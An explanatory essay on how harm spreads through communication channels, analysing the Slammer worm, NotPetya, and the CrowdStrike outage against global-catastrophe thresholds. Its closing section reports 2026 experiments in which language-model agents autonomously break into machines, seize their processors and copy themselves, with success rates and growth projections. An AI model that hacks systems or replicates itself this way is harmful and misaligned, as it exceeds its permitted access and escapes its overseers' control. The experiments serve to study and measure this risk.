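# Catastrophe through communication channels: how widely adopted technologies could spread harm, and how this compares with nuclear weapons

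## What it means for a catastrophe to travel through communication channels

A catastrophe travels through communication channels when the harm spreads as information, in the form of software, messages, beliefs, or news of what other people are doing. This is information-borne harm, and it can reach its victims without any physical agent being moved to them. A toxin has to get to the victim's body, whereas a malicious program needs a network connection and a rumour needs a listener.

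Widely adopted technologies can spread harm through routes that already exist. Once most of a society runs the same operating system or listens to the same radio station, anyone who controls the source, or finds a flaw in it, can deliver something to all those machines or people with almost no extra effort. A channel's reach is the number of people or machines it can deliver something to. When many users depend on one component, engineers call this a monoculture, after a field planted with a single crop, because one fault or attack affects them all. Nuclear weapons are usually contrasted with these technologies as a contained hazard, because scarce materials, few owners and physical location keep them from spreading by themselves.

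Information-borne harm differs from an "information hazard", a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Information-borne harm also includes harm from false information, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, and from commands, such as a dictator's order to invade a country. Bostrom's definition excludes both. But he counts a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon as an information hazard, while information-borne harm excludes it because the deaths would come from a bomb that somebody had to build and deliver. The two ideas do overlap. Accurate news that depositors are leaving a bank can ruin the bank, and Bostrom's typology has entries for the failure and misuse of information infrastructure and for artificial intelligence.

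It is harder to say whether a catastrophe traveled through communication channels when words move people to violence, because the injuries are physical. A workable test is whether anything besides the information had to travel. If the attackers already live near their victims, a broadcast can be enough to set off the violence.

### How large a global catastrophe is

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count an event that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of loss, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately left the range in between undefined because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off.

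Their partial list of past events that killed more than ten million people includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The deaths came from disease, violence and hunger. Information played a part in several of these events, through orders and ideology that helped start them, but the list includes no failed computer system or rumour as a catastrophe in its own right. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life, are an especially severe subset of catastrophic risks. The claim that corrupted information is itself an existential threat therefore requires evidence of far greater harm than ten million deaths.

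### Broadcast and contagion

In broadcast spread, one source reaches many recipients directly, as when a radio station airs a programme or a company sends out a software update. In contagious spread, each recipient passes what it receives on to others. Rumours spread this way, and so do worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines without a person's help.

The expected harm from a broadcast is a plain product:

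expected harm = users × share exposed × probability of harm × loss per person

In an invented example, a program has 100 million users, a faulty update reaches half of them before the maker withdraws it, one exposed user in a thousand suffers harm, and the average loss per harmed user is 1,000 dollars. The expected harm is 50 million dollars, far below even the lower mark on the yardstick. For a channel with a billion users to produce a loss of ten trillion dollars, the loss would have to average 10,000 dollars across all users. The formula misses harm to people who never used the product, such as passengers of an airline that did, unless the last term includes it.

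The result is an average, so it doesn't show that machines in a monoculture can all fail together. Suppose a million machines each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, about 10,000 will fail almost every time. If they all run the same component, and the 1% is the chance that this component is faulty, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all million do. The expected number of failures is 10,000 in both cases. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the usual definition of risk as probability times magnitude, but notes that global catastrophic risks are the ones of highest magnitude, whatever their probability. For anyone worried about those risks, the shared component is much worse, even though the risk is the same under the usual definition.

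Contagion needs a different quantity, the reproduction number or R, which epidemiologists use for the average number of new cases that each case produces. An outbreak grows while R is above one and shrinks when it is below. *Vulnerability of Syrian refugees in Lebanon to COVID-19*, an epidemiological paper, writes its simplest form as

R = c × p × D

where *c* is the number of contacts per unit of time, *p* is the probability of transmission at each contact, and *D* is how long a case goes on transmitting. Somebody who repeats a rumour to five people a day for four days, and convinces one in ten of them to do the same, has an R of two.

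R falls as an outbreak proceeds, because more and more contacts are with people who already have the infection or can no longer catch it, and those contacts cause no new infections. *Relaxation of social distancing restrictions*, a modelling study of COVID-19 in Manitoba, expresses this by multiplying the starting value, R0, by the fraction of the population that remains susceptible. If R0 is four, growth stops once three quarters of the population are no longer susceptible. Vaccination makes people immune before the infection reaches them, and a software patch protects machines in the same way.

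*Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) gives two cautions that also apply to computers and beliefs. First, R is the average number of new cases each case causes, so it does not measure how fast an outbreak spreads or how severe it is. Second, R depends on how people live as well as on the germ. A 2017 review cited in the paper found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. Estimates for rumours are unlikely to be more reliable. A person may hear a claim many times before believing it, and may later stop believing it, so "susceptible" and "infected" describe people only loosely when applied to rumours.

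Popular things often spread mostly by broadcast, even when they look contagious. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) reconstructed about a billion Twitter cascades from July 2011 to June 2012, each starting with a posted link to a news story, video, picture or petition. They scored each cascade by the average number of steps between any two people in it. A pure broadcast scores about two, because any two recipients are linked through the one source, while a long chain of person-to-person sharing scores much higher. Over 99 percent of cascades ended within a single generation. The popular ones included nearly every mixture of the two patterns, but scores were typically low at every size, which suggests that the largest single broadcast mostly determined how many people a cascade reached. A steep adoption curve is therefore poor evidence of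 contagion. The finding also matters for defence, because somebody can switch off the source of a broadcast.

### The Slammer worm of 2003

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, is a good test of the contagion formula because researchers measured most of the formula's terms. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a related product. A security researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002 and Microsoft had already issued a patch, so the worm could infect only unpatched machines. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they regard as a lower bound.

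The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so the number of machines it had infected took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer's count doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Although Code Red spread more slowly, it infected over 359,000 machines, several times as many as Slammer.

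The formula roughly matches the worm's early growth. Each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly one attempt in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. Each copy therefore caused a new infection about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5. If a copy ran for an hour before somebody dealt with it, its R at the outset would have been around 250. A worm with the same R would be much less alarming if each copy took a year to cause that many infections.

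If nothing slowed growth at that pace, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 138 seconds, or 16.2 doublings at 8.5 seconds each. Moore and colleagues report that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Three factors explain the difference, some much more than others.

The textbook reason growth slows is that vulnerable targets run out. Late in the outbreak, most of the vulnerable machines the worm reaches are already infected, so R falls and the growth curve bends into an S. This effect is small. On the standard S-shaped curve with the same initial doubling time, the worm reaches 90 percent of vulnerable machines after about 165 seconds, less than half a minute later than constant doubling would predict.

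Congestion did more to slow the worm. The total rate of attempts levelled off after about three minutes at a little over 55 million a second, or about 730 per copy with all 75,000 copies active. At their early pace, those copies would have sent 300 million a second. Moore and colleagues attribute the abrupt levelling-off to the worm saturating the network connections it needed to spread, and to some networks failing under the load. In terms of the formula, *c* collapsed before *p* had finished falling.

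The rest of the gap may be a measurement artefact, because ten minutes is an upper limit. Mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the addresses that the researchers were watching, so nobody could count infections accurately in the first minutes. Moore and colleagues think that most infections happened then. The scanning rate also suggests a shorter time, since at 55 million random attempts a second, 90 percent of all addresses receive at least one within about three minutes. The preliminary report gives "a little more than 10 minutes" for this, which does not fit its own scanning rate, and the journal article drops the sentence.

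No human response slowed the worm's spread. Many sites had begun to block Slammer's packets within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. The sites could block it safely partly by luck, because it used a port (a numbered entrance for one kind of traffic) that critical services seldom needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, the filters might have done more damage than the worm.

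Slammer's damage was modest compared with its speed. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but the volume of its traffic led to cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash-machine network, and disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. In an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Nicholas Weaver, one of the worm's analysts, said that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. That would have been far worse for the owners but nowhere near a global catastrophe, since each of the 75,000 machines would have to cause about 133 million dollars of loss for the total to reach ten trillion. A worm could cause losses on that scale only by infecting far more machines or by stopping machines that very many other people depend on.

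### Four proposed mechanisms

The Slammer worm could exploit only the one flaw its author had chosen in advance. Much of the present concern is about more flexible technology. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text, including computer code and commands. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expected AI to acquire a destructive potential similar to that of nuclear weapons. Their routes to disaster include cyberwarfare, persuasive propaganda and competitive races that are in nobody's interest. The International AI Safety Report groups influence, manipulation and cyberattacks under malicious use, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

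Four mechanisms recur in this literature. In an automated cyberattack, software finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's machines without a person directing each step. Persuasion changes what people believe or do by presenting arguments and claims, true or false. Manipulation bypasses people's judgement by acting on their emotions, trust or wish for approval, and it can be unintentional. In a coordination failure, people act sensibly given what they expect others to do, but all end up worse off than necessary.

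The evidence for these is uneven, partly because some are easier to observe. Researchers can count the packets an infected machine sends, but they have no comparable trace of a person changing their mind. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the finding that AI-generated content measurably shifts beliefs in experiments, but that there was still little evidence of manipulation at scale. The same summary adds that such content can be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance. Coordination failure is also hard to study because it may involve no attacker, falsehood or AI, and an accurate message about what everyone else is doing can be enough to cause it.

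## NotPetya and CrowdStrike: harm delivered by software updates

Software updates don't have to reach machines by trying random addresses, as the Slammer worm did, because computers that run a program already contact its maker and install the updates it sends, often without the user's approval. Updates have twice caused harm on a large scale. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used updates to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, which was destructive software. In July 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of its customers' computers with a faulty update.

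### The NotPetya attack

Ukrainian firms used the accounting program M.E.Doc to report their taxes. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, planted a backdoor in it, which gave them hidden access to any computer that installed the altered version. On 27 June 2017 they used the backdoor to release the program now called NotPetya. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that NotPetya infected most companies operating in Ukraine, including the local subsidiaries of multinationals. The American and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility.

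NotPetya spread first by broadcast, from one software maker to its customers, and then by contagion inside each company. It exploited a flaw in Windows with code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked two months earlier. Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw, but NotPetya also collected administrators' passwords from the memory of infected machines, so one unpatched computer could yield a password that gave it access to patched ones on the same network.

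The infection spread beyond Ukraine almost at once because subsidiaries there shared networks with their parent companies. According to news reports the next day, it had reached at least 65 countries. As in ordinary ransomware, victims saw a demand for 300 dollars to unlock their files, but the attackers had kept no record of the unlocking codes, so paying could not recover the files.

At the Danish shipping company Maersk's terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gates stopped working, and staff switched to paper. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. It lost only about 20 percent of its volume in that time because employees handled the rest by hand. Six weeks after the attack, the FedEx-owned delivery company TNT Express was still using manual processes in its operations and customer service.

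Hospitals could not improvise as easily. NotPetya cut off Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites, from the computers it used for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week, and from its administrative systems for almost a month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), which reports these details, calls the disruption a threat to public health but mentions no deaths.

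Nobody could withdraw NotPetya the way a company withdraws a bad update. Victims had to disconnect and rebuild their machines, and they could restore only the data they still had clean copies of.

### The estimate of ten billion dollars

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost, 10 billion dollars, comes from the White House and became public through a 2018 *Wired* article by Andy Greenberg. The White House's official statement in February 2018 referred only to "billions of dollars in damage". No calculation supporting the 10 billion dollar figure has been published.

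Johansmeyer (2026) compares this estimate with others in *Rewriting History*, which surveys 24 major cyber events since 1998. He found five estimates for NotPetya. Two of them, 3 billion and 57 billion, are the ends of a single range from the research organisation RAND, and he excludes both as outliers. The other three lie between 8 and 10 billion, but their agreement provides little independent evidence because the lower end matches an off-the-cuff remark that Johansmeyer himself made at an insurance workshop.

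Adding up known losses gives a smaller total. In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer could trace about 4.9 billion dollars in losses to Ukraine and named companies. He assumes that the other known victims lost little, since large listed companies would probably have had to disclose a serious loss. That reasoning is reasonable for listed companies but does not apply to small private ones.

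Even the traced losses are uncertain. Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts FedEx's loss at 300 million dollars, while Crosignani and colleagues put it at 400 million and Johansmeyer at 1 billion. For the drug company Merck, Johansmeyer counts about 1.7 billion in insurance losses, while Crosignani and colleagues found a reported cost of 670 million for 2017. Using Crosignani and colleagues' figures for both companies would reduce the traced total to about 3.3 billion.

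The estimate of Ukraine's loss is weaker still. The usual figure is 560 million dollars, or 0.5 percent of the country's annual output. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traces it to a remark by the finance minister of the time, who called it the "boldest assumption" in a news agency story that seems to have disappeared. But Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If the total damage was 10 billion dollars, Ukraine would have lost about 7 percent of its annual output. The 80 percent more likely refers to infections, since Johansmeyer cites an ESET finding that 75 percent of infections were in Ukraine.

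"Several billion dollars, perhaps ten" is about as much as the evidence supports.

### How the losses reached companies that were never infected

A company can lose money to a cyberattack even if none of its own machines are infected, because the attack may shut down a supplier it depends on. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to measure this effect for NotPetya. Using company filings and over 4,500 newspaper articles, they identified eight listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly, with reported losses totaling 1.8 billion dollars. They then found 233 customers of those firms in a commercial database of almost a million supply relationships. For comparison, they used the accounts of more than 15,000 companies from 2014 to 2018.

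Their method is known as difference-in-differences. Suppose two American firms of similar size make medical equipment, and one ships with Maersk while the other uses Evergreen Marine, which had no subsidiary in Ukraine. Any change in profits that affects the whole industry should show up in both firms. If the Maersk customer does worse than the other after June 2017, the gap is an estimate of what the attack cost it. In simplified form the equation is

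profit rate = β × after × customer + firm effect + peer-group effect for that year + error

where *after* is one for 2017 and 2018 and zero before, *customer* is one for firms that bought from a victim, and the peer group consists of firms in the same industry, country and size class. β is the effect of the attack. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and the authors found no sign that they were drifting apart before 2017.

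The customers' profits before interest and tax, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the median profit rate. This amounted to an estimated loss of 7.3 billion dollars, four times what the eight direct victims reported. The fall was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

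The evidence that this effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The standard error is 0.6 points, so the true fall could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. Converting the fall into dollars adds uncertainty because the affected customers varied widely in size, with average assets of $136 billion in the largest size class and $0.6 billion in the smallest. If every customer had lost 1.3 percent of the assets in the paper's summary table, the total would exceed $100 billion a year. The $7.3 billion figure therefore relies on a much more cautious conversion, which the authors call conservative and describe in one footnote.

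How far the loss spread matters as much as its size when judging the potential for catastrophe. It reached the victims' direct customers, but Crosignani and colleagues found no effect on those customers' own customers and no significant effect on the victims' suppliers. The direct customers ran down their cash and drew on bank credit lines at somewhat higher interest rates, but did not cut jobs or investment. Many later found additional suppliers. However, Crosignani and colleagues note that this happened during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get.

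### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon. Its "sensor", the part installed on each customer's computer, watches for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions contain code, and the company released these in stages. Between versions, it also sends small files that list patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. It sent these to all customers at once because they are meant to keep up with attackers.

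According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault began in February 2024, when the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. The definition of this feature listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern file had a wildcard ("match anything") in the last field, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The automated tests also used a wildcard there, so they did not expose the error.

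On 19 July a new file specified a real comparison for field 21. CrowdStrike's checking program passed the file because it was also written as if there would be 21 values. On customers' machines the sensor read past the end of its list into memory it should not have read. Such an error closes an ordinary application, but Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error crashes the whole computer.

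Restarting did not help, because the Falcon sensor had saved the faulty file to disk. Its driver loads early in startup so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. A typical machine read the file again and crashed before it could connect to the network and download the corrected file.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of crashed Windows systems at more than 8 million. Microsoft's more widely quoted estimate was 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute, more than the total number of computers Slammer infected.

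Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not fix computers that had already crashed. On most of these, somebody had to start the computer in a special recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they needed its recovery key first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. These percentages make the recovery look a little quicker than it was, because they include sensors that never crashed. Unlike NotPetya, the update was not designed to destroy data, and most machines worked as before once the file was deleted.

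Estimates of the outage's cost run from $1 billion to $5.4 billion, the highest coming from Parametrix, a company that models cyber risk. Johansmeyer settles on $1.7 billion, relying on a rival firm, Cyence, partly because the Parametrix figure fits badly with what insurers expected to pay. Insurers' payments are an imperfect guide to the total cost because they exclude uninsured losses. All of these figures are below the usual estimate for NotPetya, even though the outage hit millions of machines within an hour and a half.

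### Staged release

The speed that makes update channels useful for defence also lets them spread harm. When CrowdStrike's analysts see a new method of attack against one customer, they can protect the others within minutes, but a faulty update can spread just as fast. Updating more slowly is not a general solution, because NotPetya spread partly through computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's patch. Many firms reportedly delay patches because they fear interference with their other software, and an outage like CrowdStrike's gives them another reason to wait.

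Staged release is a compromise in which the maker sends an update to a small group of machines, watches them for a while, and then either sends it to larger groups or withdraws it. This limits the share of users exposed, which is one of the terms in the formula for broadcast harm.

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 percent of the machines that eventually crashed, and had stopped after an hour. Assume also that machines pick up the file at a steady rate over the 78 minutes. The numbers are then:

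| How the file goes out | Machines hit |
|---|---|
| To everyone, withdrawn after 78 minutes | 8,500,000 |
| To everyone, withdrawn after 60 minutes | about 6,500,000 |
| To 1 percent, withdrawn after 78 minutes | 85,000 |
| To 1 percent, withdrawn after 60 minutes | about 65,000 |

Reacting 18 minutes sooner saves less than a quarter of the machines, while sending the update to 1 percent of them first saves 99 percent. If each repair took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the real outage would have needed about 2.1 million hours of labour and the staged one about 16,000.

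The maker has to notice a problem in one group before updating the next. CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week. The loss of an entire 1 percent group could therefore go unnoticed in the total, so someone has to monitor that group separately. After the outage, CrowdStrike added successive groups of this kind to its release system, with a waiting period at each step, and let customers choose when and where to accept pattern files.

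Waiting has a price, because the other 99 percent go without the new protection in the meantime. A rough rule is that a delay is worthwhile as long as

chance of a faulty update × loss per crash > chance of attack during the delay × loss per attack

with both losses counted per machine. If one update in a thousand is faulty, and a successful attack costs ten times as much as a crash, then an hour's delay pays as long as fewer than one waiting machine in 10,000 would suffer the attack during that hour. Most threats are slower than this. For a worm as fast as Slammer, an hour would be far too long.

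Releasing the update in stages would have helped much less against NotPetya. Staging catches faults that appear quickly, but an attacker who controls an update can leave a backdoor idle until the last group has installed it. If the first 1 percent of machines to receive the update are on large company networks, they can also infect other machines there, so the damage can spread beyond that 1 percent. Protecting against such an attack requires securing the software maker and putting barriers inside its customers' networks.

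### Whether monoculture is to blame

Both events look like clear cases of monoculture. Ukrainian firms had little choice about their tax software, and 8.5 million machines ran the same security driver. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, says common vulnerabilities are one reason breaches occur across many firms at once, in patterns that are hard to anticipate. It also argues that companies may rationally spend too little on security, because some of the damage from an attack falls on others. The choice of software has the same problem, since a hospital that picks the most popular product considers its own risk but has little reason to consider what happens if every other hospital has picked it too.

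Still, monoculture sets only the upper limit on the damage. A staged release of CrowdStrike's faulty file to the same customers would have cut the number of crashes by 99 percent. M.E.Doc was a monoculture only in Ukraine. It got NotPetya into Maersk's Ukrainian office, but the infection reached the terminals in New Jersey through Maersk's own network. The advertising group WPP had more than half as many assets as Maersk but lost only about 15 million dollars, a twentieth as much. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to WPP's systems not being fully integrated. This is evidence from only one company, but it suggests that barriers within a network can matter as much as a variety of products.

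Shared software also prevents harm, but this is harder to see because failed attacks don't prompt inquiries. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between 57 and 109 billion dollars in 2016. If widely shared security products prevented losses equal to a tenth of the lower figure, they would save 5.7 billion dollars a year, slightly more than the highest estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. No one has measured the real fraction. But if it is anywhere near a tenth, giving up shared products to avoid an occasional outage would, on average, lose more money than it saved.

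However, the average leaves out the danger of many machines failing together. The practical answer is probably to keep the shared products but have a second way of working wherever a stoppage would be intolerable. Customers with five or more suppliers in the NotPetya study had such a backup, and Maersk's staff had a cruder one in their paper documents.

### Both losses against the yardstick

NotPetya caused an estimated 10 billion dollars in damage, by the usual figure. This equals Bostrom and Cirkovic's lower threshold and is a thousandth of the 10 trillion dollars they count as a global catastrophe. The CrowdStrike outage caused less damage, between 1/5,900 and 1/1,850 of that higher threshold. Neither event has a known death toll close to the corresponding thresholds for deaths.

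No past case was much larger. The 24 events Johansmeyer lists, which span 26 years of attacks and accidents, caused losses of between 350 and 380 billion in 2025 dollars, depending on whether one adds up his individual entries or his category totals. That is under 4 percent of ten trillion. The largest entries are email worms from 2003 and 2004, at about 73 billion each, but those estimates come from much weaker sources than the ones for NotPetya. Johansmeyer concludes that there seems to be a limit to the economic harm that cyberattacks can do.

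The record supports a weaker conclusion, because twenty-four events can show what is typical but are weak evidence of the worst that is possible, and none of them was an all-out attempt to do as much damage as possible. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on the global financial system costs 3.5 trillion dollars over five years, which is still only about a third of the yardstick. Johansmeyer doubts such extrapolations because they start from so little data.

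The cost of a larger failure depends on whether losses grow in proportion to the number of machines hit. If they do, an update that crashed a hundred times as many machines as the CrowdStrike outage, or roughly every Windows computer in the world, would cost between 170 and 540 billion dollars, based on that outage's average of 200 to 635 dollars per machine. That would be by far the worst computer failure in history, but at most about 5 percent of ten trillion dollars. However, proportional growth is an optimistic assumption. NotPetya's indirect victims coped because other suppliers were still working and banks were still lending, and victims of a failure large enough to stop both would not have that help.

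## Laboratory worms that use language models to choose their attacks

NotPetya and the Slammer worm carried attacks that people had written in advance, so they could not compromise a machine if those attacks failed. In 2026, three research teams tested whether a language model could instead work out a new attack, or a new installation, for each machine. Researchers at the University of Toronto led one experiment. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran another, and the AI company Anthropic ran the third.

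### Why patching one flaw stops only a fixed worm

WannaCry, a worm with a fixed set of attacks, encrypted hundreds of thousands of Windows systems in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. It relied on a Windows flaw that NotPetya also used later that year. Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that appeared in 2016, searched the internet for household devices and tried their factory-set passwords. Its prepared attacks limited it to a narrow range of devices, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

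A worm guided by a language model checks what its target machine runs, identifies a possible weakness, tries an attack and uses the result to choose the next one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, call this "generated logic", in contrast to the "encoded logic" of older worms. The worm can exploit published software flaws, which a patch removes. It can also exploit setup mistakes, such as an unchanged factory password, which software patches don't usually fix.

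Suppose a fixed worm relies on one flaw that 5 percent of machines have. Patching that flaw everywhere leaves the worm with no targets. Now suppose an adaptive worm can use any of 20 weaknesses, each found independently in 5 percent of machines. About 64 percent of machines have at least one of these weaknesses, and removing one weakness everywhere lowers that share to about 62 percent.

### What each further infection costs the attacker

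A worm with fixed attacks costs its author almost nothing per extra machine, but it cannot adjust to machines the author did not expect. Human experts can adjust, but somebody has to pay them for every target. If a team's work costs 10,000 dollars per target and succeeds half the time, it is profitable on average only when a successful break-in is worth more than 20,000 dollars.

Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm removes this trade-off. Their worm runs its language model on the processors of machines it has already taken over, so they put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero. Even a small firm's server worth 50 dollars to a criminal would then be worth attacking. The model is open-weight, so no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account or refusing a request.

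The attacker's computing cost can fairly be called zero because the victims pay it, provided the worm finds machines powerful enough to run its model. That figure leaves out the cost of building the worm and the risk of getting caught, which probably rises with each infection.

### The Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and household devices, and planted at least one weakness in each. In each of 15 runs, they released a single copy of the worm, which had no prior knowledge of the network, and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor (GPU).

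In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 hosts as 73.8 percent of the network, but the correct figure is 70 percent. Their figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

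The worm gained control in 44 percent of attempts. When it failed, the model had usually chosen a sensible attack but written faulty code for it. Once in control, the worm copied itself 88 percent of the time, using tools that the researchers had written for the purpose. Multiplying these rates gives about 39 percent for a complete attack, close to the 37 percent in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Retries made up for much of this failure rate, because other copies could attack a machine that had resisted the first. If each attempt had an independent 39 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 86 percent of the time.

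The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. Three hosts had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026. With access to published advisories, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these hosts. Real-world attackers had exploited one of the three flaws within ten hours of its disclosure, so exploiting new flaws quickly isn't unique to AI, but a worm that reads advisories could make it routine.

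The Toronto evidence for a worm that runs on stolen computing power is weaker than the headline result suggests, because Guan and colleagues did not test the whole cycle, from break-in to captured processor, in a single experiment. In the 15 main runs, the worm's language model ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers supplied, not on processors the worm had captured. They tested the capture of processors separately, giving the worm administrator passwords for the target machines at the start. It set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

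The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. A contagion normally speeds up at first as new copies make more copies, but the Toronto worm's early growth was roughly linear. A likely reason is that all the copies in a run shared a fixed amount of computing power, enough for about ten requests at a time. If so, a worm that actually captured processors might accelerate.

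### Palisade's 13,000 simulated copies

Shortly before Palisade's experiment, AI agents had seemed unable to replicate themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested seven leading models on the separate steps of replication, and they could not complete all of them. Palisade tested agents on the whole process and published the experiment in May 2026. According to the abstract of its paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable web application and start a working copy of itself on the machine behind it. That copy could then attack the next machine.

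The closed models in the test could not copy themselves, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights (the numerical parameters) on their own servers. The agents using these models installed the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives a success rate of around 5 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

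Palisade also built a simulator that projects these results forward from two measurements, the success rate and the time each replication takes. With Opus 4.6 and no shortage of targets, it produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, as the blog Live in the Future reports. Simple compounding gives the same result. Suppose every copy attacks one new machine per round and succeeds 81 percent of the time. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 each round:

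copies after *n* rounds = (1 + success rate)ⁿ

Sixteen rounds give 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,300 copies. To fit into twelve hours, each round must take about 45 minutes. Holding that pace fixed for every model shows how strongly the outcome depends on the success rate:

| Model | Success per attempt | Copies after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 5% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% | 3–16 |
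| Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 | 33% | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 13,300 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose about 16-fold, while the projected number of copies rose about 6,000-fold. Gains in reliability that look modest can therefore greatly increase a worm's spread. Likewise, any defence that makes attempts fail slightly more often greatly reduces the number of copies after sixteen rounds.

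The Opus figure is also weak because the Opus agent's copies ran Qwen, so they should attack at Qwen's success rate. If the original agent kept succeeding 81 percent of the time and all its descendants succeeded 33 percent of the time, there would be about 230 copies after twelve hours. To reach 13,000, the descendants would need to run stolen Opus weights or keep buying access to Opus, which Anthropic could cut off.

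A limited supply of machines also changes the result. Suppose only 1,000 suitable machines exist, and each copy picks one at random without knowing which are already infected. Growth is almost unaffected for the first few hours. The worm has infected nearly half the machines after about eight hours, and then more and more attempts reach machines that are already infected, until all 1,000 are.

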